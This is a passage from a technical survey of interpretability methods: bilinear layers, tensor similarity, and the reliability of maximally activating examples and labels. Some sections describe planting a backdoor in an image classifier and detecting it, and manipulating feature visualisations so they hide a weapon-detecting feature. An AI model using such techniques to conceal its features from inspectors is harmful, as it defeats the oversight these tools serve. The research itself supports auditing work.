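Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use a form of attention in which each head has two QK matrices, Ω_1 and Ω_2. The head's weight on a key s for a query r is the product of two scores, and it writes

Σ_s (r^T Ω_1 s)(r^T Ω_2 s) W_OV s.

Each score contains r once and s once, so the weight has degree 4 in the stream vectors. Multiplying by W_OV s raises the degree by one, so the head is a degree-5 polynomial. Rotary position encoding does not change the degree, because it is a fixed linear operation for any given pair of positions.

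Without softmax, the weight on one key doesn't depend on the scores of the others, so an analyst can study each key separately. But adding the same amount to every key's score now changes the weights, so bias terms that softmax would cancel matter again.

Signs are harder to interpret in bilinear attention because the attention weights can be negative. Softmax weights are always positive, so if a key's OV output lowers a token's logit, attending to that key lowers it too. A bilinear weight is the product of two scores. If the scores on a key are 3 and −2, the weight is −6, and an OV output that would lower the logit of "Mary" by 0.5 at a weight of 1 raises it by 3 instead. The earlier test for copying heads, which looks for positive eigenvalues in the OV matrix, therefore fails unless the sign of the weight is also known. The sign of a single score means little, because flipping the signs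 of Ω_1 and Ω_2 together leaves the head unchanged, as does flipping Ω_1 and W_OV together.

The SVD also gives more terms for a bilinear head than for a softmax head. With 64-dimensional heads, a softmax head's score has 64 terms, one for each singular pair. A bilinear head's weight has up to 64 × 64 = 4,096, because every singular pair of Ω_1 multiplies every singular pair of Ω_2. In GPT-2 small, a few terms dominate a softmax head's score on a given prompt. The same might be true of bilinear heads, but the softmax results don't establish it.

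### Analysing a stack without its full tensor

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, worked out how to decompose a stack of bilinear layers as one object. Their main example has three layers and a 256-dimensional hidden space. Each layer doubles the degree, so the model computes polynomials of degree up to eight, with a constant coordinate in the input supplying the lower-degree terms. Storing every coefficient in one tensor would take about 256⁸, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹, entries for each output.

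They avoid building it by treating the eight copies of the input as separate inputs. The output is then linear in each copy, and the network becomes a binary tree with the last layer at its root. All branches at the same depth share weights, so the calculation needs only one pass through each layer in each direction.

The first pass runs from the input to the output. It writes each layer as a product RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular unit vectors, keeps Q and moves R into the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged. The second pass runs back from the output and computes a Gram matrix at each point between layers. At the top, this is U^T U, where U is the unembedding matrix. Below a layer with weights f_ajk, which multiply inputs j and k to give output a, it is

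G_jj′ = Σ_{a,b,k} f_ajk H_ab f_bj′k,

where H is the Gram matrix above the layer. The eigenvectors of G are singular vectors of the whole network at that point, and the eigenvalues measure how much of the full tensor depends on each one. The last step removes the directions with small eigenvalues.

Decomposing each layer separately can rank directions quite differently. For example, a layer may write strongly along one direction and weakly along another, while the next layer reads only the weak one. The first layer's SVD then ranks the strong direction first, but the Gram matrix gives it an eigenvalue of zero.

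Dooms and colleagues tested the method on SVHN, a dataset of street photographs of house numbers. At four points in the network, separate SVDs gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229, while the whole-network method gave between 2.1 and 13.3. Removing about 70% of the dimensions left the model's accuracy at about 85%, and removing about 90% reduced it only slightly. They can also bound how much any truncation changes the full tensor, but not how much it changes the loss.

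In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight, measured by norm, was on interactions with the constant coordinate. Multiplying a feature by a constant is a linear operation, so these layers mostly added features together. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the top eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the pixels almost as if the earlier layers were linear, which produced recognisable digits.

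This is a mild test of the analysis on deep models, because the model gains little from its extra layers. A one-layer version reached 83.8%, against 85.4% for three layers and only 23% for a linear model, so a single layer apparently provides most of the benefit of the nonlinearity. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret because of complicated interactions across layers. CompInterp (2025), their project website, describes the extension to convolutional networks and transformers as work in progress.

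### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same kind of recursion to compare two networks. Comparing their weights entry by entry is unreliable, because reordering the hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Comparing their outputs on a dataset misses any difference that the dataset doesn't reveal. Their alternative, tensor similarity, is the cosine between the networks' full tensors:

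sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

For a single layer, they define the inner product as the average of A(x) · B(x) over inputs x drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. No sampling is necessary, because this average has a closed form. For two bilinear layers with one output each and interaction matrices Q_A and Q_B, it is

⟨A, B⟩ = 2 trace(Q_A Q_B) + trace(Q_A) trace(Q_B).

The functions A(x) = x_1² and B(x) = x_2² have interaction matrices with no nonzero entry in common, so the ordinary cosine between the matrices is zero. The formula gives an inner product of 1 and squared norms of 3, so the tensor similarity is 1/3. It is positive because neither output is ever negative.

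The main guarantee is that the similarity is 1 if and only if A is a positive multiple of B for every input. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which allows a cosine of 1 only for proportional vectors. Polynomials that are proportional almost everywhere under a Gaussian are proportional everywhere, because a Gaussian gives every region some probability.

For deeper networks, the recursion starts with the identity matrix and computes a Gram matrix between the two networks after each layer:

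G_ab = Σ A_ajk H_jj′ H_kk′ B_bj′k′,

where H is now the Gram matrix from the layer below and the sum runs over j, k, j′ and k′. The trace of the last one is the inner product. Every matrix in this calculation is only as large as the layers are wide.

The recursion symmetrizes each layer's tensor separately, because symmetrizing the full tensor would require building it. As a result, a similarity of 1 still guarantees that two deep networks compute proportional functions, but networks that compute the same function can also have low similarity. For example, one network could compute x_1² and x_2² in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another computes x_1 x_2 and then squares it. Both compute x_1² x_2², but their first layers have no terms in common, so the first Gram matrix and the similarity are both zero.

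### Forgetting, grokking and a backdoor

Three of the four experiments used models with one bilinear layer. In the first, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a model on the SVHN digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, then removed the 9s from the training data and later put them back. Models usually lose an ability when training no longer requires it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tensor similarity separated the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without. When the researchers compared only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9, the checkpoints after the removal matched those from before the model had seen any 9s. Comparing outputs or raw weights gave much weaker patterns.

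The second model learned addition modulo 113 from 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Its training accuracy peaked almost immediately, and its accuracy on the other pairs later jumped from chance to perfect, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Tensor similarity divided training into initialisation, memorisation and the final solution. It also showed that the model kept changing after its accuracy was perfect. The Fourier frequencies the model used for addition settled only near the end of training.

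For the third experiment, they added a backdoor to an SVHN model by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images as 9s. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. To measure how clearly each method detected the change, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the change and subtracted the average similarity across it:

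| What is compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if the analyst already has the trigger, which is rarely true of a real backdoor. Tensor similarity detects the change without the trigger, and an analyst who does not know the target digit could check all ten slices. But the method needs checkpoints from before and after the change, and it does not identify the change as a backdoor. The 0.24 would be easier to interpret next to the same measurement after an equal amount of further training on clean images.

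The last experiment used a language model with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, trained on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile. Across 101 checkpoints, the other measures mostly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods, and the model's predictions of short word sequences also kept changing through most of training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not work out what changed between periods. They acknowledge that their experiments are better evidence that changes can be detected than that they can be traced to particular components.

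### Gaussian inputs are not text

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the method data-free. It uses only the models' weights, but it assumes a Gaussian distribution of inputs when it averages over them. A language model receives sequences of token embeddings. Each position holds one of a finite set of vectors, and the sequence follows strong patterns from one position to the next. A Gaussian vector is not the embedding of any token. Two models could therefore have a low similarity because they differ on inputs that no text can produce, or a high similarity despite differing on a few important sentences.

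High degrees make this worse, and two layers of bilinear attention can produce terms of degree 25. If x is a standard Gaussian variable, values about seven standard deviations from zero contribute most to the average of (x²⁵)², although such values almost never occur.

To test other distributions, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer models to find the position of the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions. It fell to 0.61 when the fourth number was always −10, because the fourth position was then never the correct answer and many of the model's weights had no effect on its output. Text is similar in that it also leaves large parts of the input space unused. An analyst can replace the Gaussian average in the definition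 with one based on real data, but the result then depends on a dataset.

### How well these models perform

Exact analysis is of limited use if the models that allow it perform badly. In a comparison on SVHN by Dooms and colleagues, ReLU networks with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points more accurate than bilinear ones, although they say that their bilinear networks match the accuracy of ordinary ones. They also found that ReLU networks benefited from more passes through the data, while bilinear ones sometimes did not.

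The largest test of a language model with both bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs is an informal experiment by a senior author on the tensor similarity paper. It compared four models of about 500 million parameters, covering each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLPs with softmax or bilinear attention. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of web text to reach the same loss. Replacing SwiGLU added almost no batches, so most of the increase came from replacing softmax attention.

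This small gap comes with several qualifications. The second pair of query and key matrices gave the models with bilinear attention about 10% more parameters. At the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. The experimenter estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so the exact methods would not cover them completely.

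Speed may eventually favour bilinear attention. If q_1, k_1, q_2 and k_2 are a head's two pairs of query and key vectors, then

(q_1 · k_1)(q_2 · k_2) = (q_1 ⊗ q_2) · (k_1 ⊗ k_2),

where ⊗ lists all products of one entry from each vector. The head can therefore add up its keys once instead of comparing every query with every key, which makes its cost proportional to the length of the text. With 128-dimensional heads, this takes fewer operations than softmax attention for texts longer than about 16,000 tokens. The cost is some flexibility, because the matrix of attention weights then has rank at most 128².

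Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) report in *Tensor Methods for Language Models* that current production models have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters, at least 20 times as many as the models in this comparison. They found only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse the multilinear structure of language models, and the studies of bilinear models here share several authors. Independent replication and a comparison across several much larger model sizes would help test these results.

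### Models that use SwiGLU and softmax

The main objection is that deployed models are not bilinear. Most use SwiGLU in their MLPs and softmax in their attention, so exact results about bilinear models may not apply to them. Researchers have offered three replies, all about the MLPs.

One way to get bilinear layers is to convert an existing model. SwiGLU's activation function is z · sigmoid(βz), with β = 1. Setting β to 0 turns this into z/2, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues did this to TinyLlama-1.1B and then fine-tuned it on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Reducing β gradually gave the same final loss as setting it to 0 at the start.

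| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2.559 |
| Original, fine-tuned | 105 million | 2.294 |
| Bilinear | 105 million | 2.450 |
| Bilinear | 500 million | 2.354 |

The bilinear models beat the original only because TinyLlama's pretraining used a different mix of text. The fairer comparison is with the fine-tuned original, which had stopped improving at 105 million tokens. After nearly five times as much data, the bilinear model's loss was still 0.06 higher, but it was still improving. The conversion takes little training compared with pretraining, which used 3 trillion tokens. Pearce and colleagues warn that it may change the model's knowledge and circuits in unpredictable ways, and they recommend using the converted model as well as studying it. They measured its loss but did not test whether its eigenvectors are interpretable or describe the original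 model.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, instead designed an activation that stays close to bilinear:

σ(z) = (z − c · sgn(z)) / (1 + λ|z|), with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5.

Apart from a small jump at zero, this is nearly linear for small z, and it levels off towards 2 or −2 for large z. An eigendecomposition of the weights therefore only approximates the layer. On shallow networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the most important eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those of a bilinear network. Fashion-MNIST accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.6% for the bilinear network and 86.8% for SwiGLU. In a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, all five activations tested had losses between 1.902 and 1.907, too close to rank with confidence. Abohwo and Mosen did not examine eigenvectors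 in the language model. Their activation also requires training a new model, so it does not help to read existing ones.

The third reply applies directly to existing SwiGLU weights. Dar, in *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, compares a SwiGLU layer with the bilinear layer that has the same weights. A SwiGLU unit computes

(w · x)(v · x) sigmoid(v · x),

which is the bilinear unit times a gate between 0 and 1. As x grows, each gate approaches 0 or 1, and the gates that close for x open for −x. The SwiGLU outputs for x and −x then add up to the bilinear output, so at least one of them must be at least half as large. A direction that strongly drives the bilinear layer therefore strongly drives the SwiGLU layer, with one sign or the other.

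Dar regards the need for arbitrarily large inputs as a weakness, since real models don't receive them, but the argument works without it. For any number z, sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1, and the product (w · x)(v · x) is the same for x and −x. Writing S for the SwiGLU layer and B for the bilinear one, we get

S(x) + S(−x) = B(x)

for inputs of any length. The eigenvectors of the bilinear layer thus give an exact account of the average of S(x) and S(−x). They say nothing about the difference between the two, which can be just as large, and a model that receives x may never receive −x. Other directions may also drive the SwiGLU layer harder than any eigenvector does. Dar reports no experiments. A first one could compute the eigenvectors for a trained SwiGLU model and measure how well they predict the layer's output on ordinary text.

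None of these proposals has a comparable answer for softmax. The converted TinyLlama still has softmax attention, so its MLP layers can be decomposed exactly but the model as a whole cannot. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that fully bilinear models would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if nobody deployed them. But nobody has yet used such models to make a whole language model readable. The experimenter who trained the 500-million-parameter models has since written that even one the size of GPT-2 small is still too hard to interpret.

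## Explaining a component by the inputs that activate it most

Pearce and colleagues could display the eigenvectors of their image classifiers as pictures because the inputs were pixels. A singular vector of a language model is hard to interpret without associated text, so researchers usually find the inputs that activate the component most strongly and look for what they have in common.

The strongest activations are a good place to start. An OV singular pair adds σ_k (v_k · x) u_k to the residual stream, so its effect grows in proportion to the projection v_k · x. An eigenvector of a bilinear layer contributes λ (e · x)², so tripling the projection multiplies the effect by nine. A small projection may come only from overlap between unrelated features. Low-rank approximations of bilinear layers also fit better where a feature is strongly active.

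Examples are also easy to read, and reading twenty of them may reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to test for, which a classifier trained only to detect gender in a model's activations cannot do. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, apply automatic labelling of this kind to the singular vectors of QK and OV matrices. They offer it as an alternative to the usual method of picking a task and testing which attention heads matter for it.

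### Searching a corpus for one direction

Suppose the direction is v, the read vector of an OV singular pair. The analyst runs the model over a corpus and computes the dot product of v with the stream vector that the head receives at each token. The analyst ranks the tokens by this number and reads the top ones in context, then proposes a label, such as "women's first names", and tests it on text not used in the ranking.

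The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the inputs at the bottom of the ranking matter as much as those at the top. For an eigenvector of a bilinear layer, inputs at both ends produce a large squared term. Ranking by the square would mix two groups of inputs that may have nothing in common, so it is better to rank by the projection and label each end separately.

*Observable Propagation* (2023) used such a search to check whether directions it had derived for one attention head concerned gender. It ranked a million tokens from the Pile. For one direction, the top two tokens were both "abeth", with scores of 18.4 and 17.4, from passages about the sculptor Elisabeth Frink. The context shows that "abeth" is part of a woman's name, which would be hard to tell from a vocabulary list. Top examples can also repeat each other, as these two do, so a long list may contain less evidence than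 its length suggests.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated the procedure for SAE features. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and asked it for a label. They then tested whether a language model could use the label to tell which new excerpts activate the feature. They estimate that labelling a million features this way would cost $200.

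What the search finds depends on the corpus. In sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer never activated on 10 million tokens. With text from the Pile, which was closer to the SAEs' training data, the figure was 1%.

To decide which excerpts activate a singular vector, the analyst has to choose a threshold, because a projection onto the vector is almost never exactly zero. SAE features don't need this choice because they are exactly zero on most tokens, so an excerpt either activates a feature or doesn't. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) counts a 64-token excerpt as a positive example if its peak activation exceeds a set threshold.

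Specific and uncommon words may also appear near the top of the lists for many OV read vectors, regardless of what distinguishes those vectors from each other. Cho and colleagues estimated how much information each of 800 words carries by measuring how far the word shifts a model's answers to 150 questions. Words that carried more information, such as the names of famous people, had larger projections onto the right singular vectors of OV matrices. Comparing the top examples for several read vectors in the same head would help identify the words that are particular to one of them.

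### Attention needs pairs of tokens

A QK matrix scores a query against a key, so its maximising input is a pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 500,500 pairs in which a token attends to itself or to an earlier token. For one pair of singular vectors, the term σ_k (u_k · r)(v_k · s) is large and positive when both projections are large in magnitude and have the same sign, whether positive or negative. The top token pairs may therefore mix two patterns, such as verbs attending to their subjects and closing brackets attending to opening ones. The analyst can separate the two patterns by grouping the pairs by the sign of their projections.

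The attention a key gets also depends on the scores of the other keys in the prompt, because softmax normalizes across them. Suppose one prompt has two keys with scores of 30 and 40, and another has two keys with scores of 10 and −14. After GPT-2 small divides the scores by 8 and applies softmax, the key with a score of 30 gets about 22% of the attention in its prompt, and the key with a score of 10 gets about 95% in its own. Ranking query-key pairs by raw score would put the key that gets 22% well above the one that gets 95%.

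Ranking by attention weight favors tokens early in a text, because they have few keys to attend to. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1. To account for this, Franco and colleagues suggest that a head attends to a key only if the weight is above 1/m, where m is the number of keys. Another option is relative attention, which is a key's score minus the average score of the other keys.

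A label for a head should also predict how the head distributes its attention over a whole context. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes a test of this. A language model is given the label, a text and a query token, and predicts the attention to each earlier token on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt's example is a head that attends from a vowel to itself and to earlier vowels. With "e" as the query in "a b c d e", the correct prediction is 10 for "a" and "e" and 0 for the consonants. A label that names one high-scoring key but misses one with a higher score would do badly on this test.

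### Maximisers that the model never produces

The closed-form maximiser requires no search because it is the top singular vector or eigenvector. But it is the maximiser over all unit vectors, and the model produces only some of them. Before the first layer of GPT-2 small, the residual stream at each position is a token embedding plus a position vector. With about 50,000 tokens and 1,024 positions, there are about 51 million possible vectors, and none of them has to be close to the maximiser.

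Features that never occur together create a similar gap. Take the earlier bilinear output (d_1 · x)² + (d_2 · x)², where the unit vectors d_1 and d_2 have a cosine of 0.5. Its maximum over unit inputs is 1.5, reached at the top eigenvector, which lies halfway between d_1 and d_2. If the features stand for two concepts that no text contains at once, the model may never produce that vector. An input with only one of the features gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A corpus search would then return some texts about the first concept and some about the second, and neither group would match the eigenvector.

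In high dimensions, even the best real example may be far from the maximiser. If a million stream vectors pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given singular vector would have a cosine of about 0.18 with it, so about 97% of its squared length would lie along other directions. Real stream vectors are not random, and a direction the model uses should have closer matches. Still, a top example always contains much besides the direction it is supposed to explain, and a reader may focus on the wrong part.

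### What people learn from maximising images

For image models, researchers can construct a maximising input by optimisation. They start with a noise image and adjust its pixels to raise the activation of a unit, which in these studies is a neuron or a channel. They call the result a feature visualisation. Its supporters argue that it isolates what makes the unit activate, whereas photographs contain misleading correlations. For example, a photograph of a dog's eye usually contains the rest of the dog's face too.

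*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim with people. Each participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The participant then saw two copies of another photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and had to choose which copy activated the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

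Participants were right 68% of the time with optimised reference images according to the abstract, or 67% according to the results section. They scored 66–67% with photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. Each type of reference image was significantly better than none, but the optimised images were not significantly better than the others. Each condition had 50 crowd workers. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, did only 1–6 points better.

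The 60% is how often people guessed correctly without any information about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63%. The reference images helped, but they raised accuracy by less than people had already gained over random guessing by looking at the photograph alone.

In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel published a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Participants now saw reference images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two different photographs activated it strongly. Accuracy was about 80% when the references were photographs. Optimised images were less helpful for every network, and neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand.

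The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two photographs were the most and least activating in the dataset. For two networks, the researchers instead drew the test photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than about 99% of the dataset does. With optimised reference images, accuracy on a harder version of the task was close to chance.

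The activations formed one smooth distribution with no separate group at the top, which suggests that the harder task is not unfair on the grounds that units do something different at their strongest activations. Across units, the drop in accuracy on the harder task was also only weakly related to accuracy on the easy one. People can therefore understand a unit's strongest activations well and still fail to predict its ordinary ones.

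### Different datasets suggest different concepts

The clearest evidence against reading only top examples in language models comes from a study of BERT, a text model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) represented each of 624,712 sentences by a 768-dimensional vector from the model's last layer, then ranked the sentences along individual neurons and along random directions.

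The sentences came from four datasets, and a neuron's top examples often suggested a different concept in each. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, it was most active on sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it was most active on sentences about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The top examples from any one dataset looked consistent, but neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the datasets.

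Two annotators also judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top examples or random ones:

| Sentences shown | Both saw a pattern (%) | Neither did (%) | They disagreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 82 | 0 | 18 |
| Random sentences | 14 | 48 | 38 |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons when judged by the inputs that activated them most. A common theme in a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction, and this also applies to singular vectors. This makes random directions in the trained model's own space a stricter control than the random matrices that Millidge and Black used.

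Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so if a sentence about songs ranks highly along some direction, its neighbours do too. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so the most extreme sentences along a given direction come from a different neighbourhood in each dataset. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

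A few unusual sentences supplied many of the top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations. Removing these sentences did not eliminate the illusion.

The study also found directions with a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups and counted how often common tokens appeared in each. For only about 1.6% of neuron and token pairs, the token's frequency rose steadily with activation in all four datasets or fell steadily in all four, but chance would almost never produce such agreement. The researchers measured these trends over the full range of activations and warn that the directions would be hard to identify from their top sentences.

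### What a maximum leaves open

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on what maximising inputs can reveal. They considered functions that turn an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. The user knows which images give the lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are, and must predict the activation for other images. Always guessing the midpoint of these two values gives an error of at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee correctly identifying whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

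Two linear functions of two pixels illustrate the problem:

f(x) = 0.1 x_1 + 0.9 x_2 and g(x) = 0.9 x_1 + 0.1 x_2.

The functions f and g of a two-pixel image both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). But for the image (1, 0), f gives 0.1 and g gives 0.9, so the maximising image does not show which pixel matters more.

This example depends on the shape of the input space. Among unit vectors, w · x reaches its maximum of ‖w‖ at w/‖w‖, so the maximiser and the maximum determine the function. The unit vector that maximises the projection onto a singular vector is the singular vector itself, so describing the projection by that maximiser loses no information. The problem returns when an analyst describes the projection by the text that maximises it, because all the earlier layers process the text before it reaches the component. The top singular pair of a whole matrix also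 does not determine the remaining terms of its decomposition.

Geirhos and colleagues modified InceptionV1 so that optimised inputs misrepresent what a unit detects in photographs. Their fooling circuit includes a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that appear during optimisation. A unit in the circuit copies the activation of a feather detector when the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut detector when it is artificial. Optimising an input for this unit therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit detects feathers in photographs. Adding such circuits throughout the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

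Feature visualisations can mislead even when nobody has tampered with the network. Geirhos and colleagues passed visualisations for particular classes through an unmodified InceptionV1 and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the activations for photographs of a class were about as dissimilar to those for visualisations of that class as to those for photographs of other classes. The similarity between photographs and visualisations of the same class rose only in later layers. An optimised image can therefore activate the intended unit through largely different processing in earlier layers. They recommend using feature visualisations to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset examples too.

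The fooling circuit leaves extra units in the network, which an inspector could notice. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar effect by fine-tuning the existing weights. Their training loss has one part that keeps activations on real images unchanged. The other part reshapes the unit's response to artificial images along the path from the usual starting noise to a target image q_t. Along that path, the activation at a point q should be

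C − (γ/2) ‖q_t − q‖²,

where C and γ are constants and γ is positive. Each step uphill then leads towards the target.

In one test, researchers trained a weapon detector to classify assault rifles as harmless, then manipulated it to hide the feature responsible. Afterwards, the feature's visualisation resembled a penguin, although the feature still distinguished rifles perfectly. The detector still recognised 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before the manipulation.

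Dataset search mostly exposed the manipulation. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the rifle feature were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. In another test, the researchers made a wolf spider unit's visualisation look like a Dalmatian. About 72 of its top 100 photographs stayed the same, but the new top photograph was of a Dalmatian, which would have misled an analyst who looked only at that one. Bareeva and colleagues also cite an attack by Nanfack and colleagues that changes the top dataset examples themselves.

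The human studies, the fooling circuit and the manipulated visualisations all concern image models. Optimised inputs are less common for text, and an eigendecomposition doesn't involve optimising an input from noise, so an attacker can't manipulate that process. The gap between a component's extreme activations and the rest of its range applies more directly to text, because the theorem does not depend on the kind of data and a related problem has been found in BERT. The gap may be larger for singular vectors. If the projections onto a singular vector followed a normal distribution, the most extreme 0.1% of tokens would account for only about 1.3% of the sum of squared projections. Real distributions may have heavier tails, but most of a singular pair's output could still come from tokens outside any list of top activations.

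### Sampling the whole range of activations

One response to these objections is to choose examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in language models. Labels based only on the top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but often failed to describe weaker activations. Random sampling from a wider set gave labels that covered more cases but sometimes described the strongest ones less well. Taking examples from each tenth of the range could produce labels too broad to be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each quarter of the nonzero activations.

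Adding more examples seems to help only a little. *FADE* (2025) tested 5, 15 and 50 samples and found that larger numbers improved descriptions, but not substantially. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes earlier results as flat between 10 and 60 examples. Variety may matter more than number, and the same paper compares 16 top examples with 16 chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. Choosing varied examples would reduce the kind of repetition seen with Elisabeth Frink.

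### Testing labels on new text

A label is easier to trust if it predicts activations on text that was not used to write it. Researchers test this in several ways. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts each token's activation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, the language model only decides whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In their fuzzing test, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. A label that names the right tokens but leaves out their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

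Such tests catch poor labels, but the scores are themselves unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that a feature always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Each cell gives Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second:

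| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores were fairly stable when only the wording changed, but a new random draw from the same corpus changed which features scored well. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Reliability was low partly because the features are similar, and noise easily hides small differences between them. Changing the corpus can also reveal a real difference, such as a feature that responds only to computer code. But scores were unstable even between the Pile and another general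 collection of web text.

This instability did not show up in the average scores. For Pythia-160M, the mean detection score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four corpora. An average over hundreds of features may therefore be informative even when a single feature's score is not. This is inconvenient for studying singular vectors, because an analyst often wants to know what one direction in one head does.

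Poor labels also affect work that builds on them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 explanations that scored zero against existing labels. In 43.5% of cases, the original label, which a language model had written from activating examples, was at fault. The sample contains only explanations that scored zero, so it does not show how common bad labels are overall.

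Counterexamples make both labels and tests more precise. Suppose a direction responds only to drug dosages, and every excerpt that activates it is about medicine. If the comparison excerpts come from random text, the label "medicine" will still score well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests labels on excerpts where the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. Each test set in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* includes ten near misses and ten excerpts that do not activate the feature at all.

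*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses counterexamples earlier, when writing the label. It gives a vision-language model some of a unit's top images and similar images that activate the unit less than average, and reports that this produces more specific labels. This finding comes from image models and may not hold as strongly for text.

A demanding test of a singular vector in a language model would combine these improvements. An analyst could label both ends of the vector using text from the full range of projections, then score the labels on several independent samples of new text that include near misses. Repeating this for random directions in the same head's 64-dimensional space would show whether the singular vector is any easier to describe than a random direction.

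## Do singular vectors match the features a model uses?

Sparse decompositions of attention are most useful if each singular vector represents a feature the model uses. SVD cannot guarantee this, because it returns perpendicular directions for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. Researchers disagree about whether the features in trained models match the singular vectors.

### Many exact decompositions

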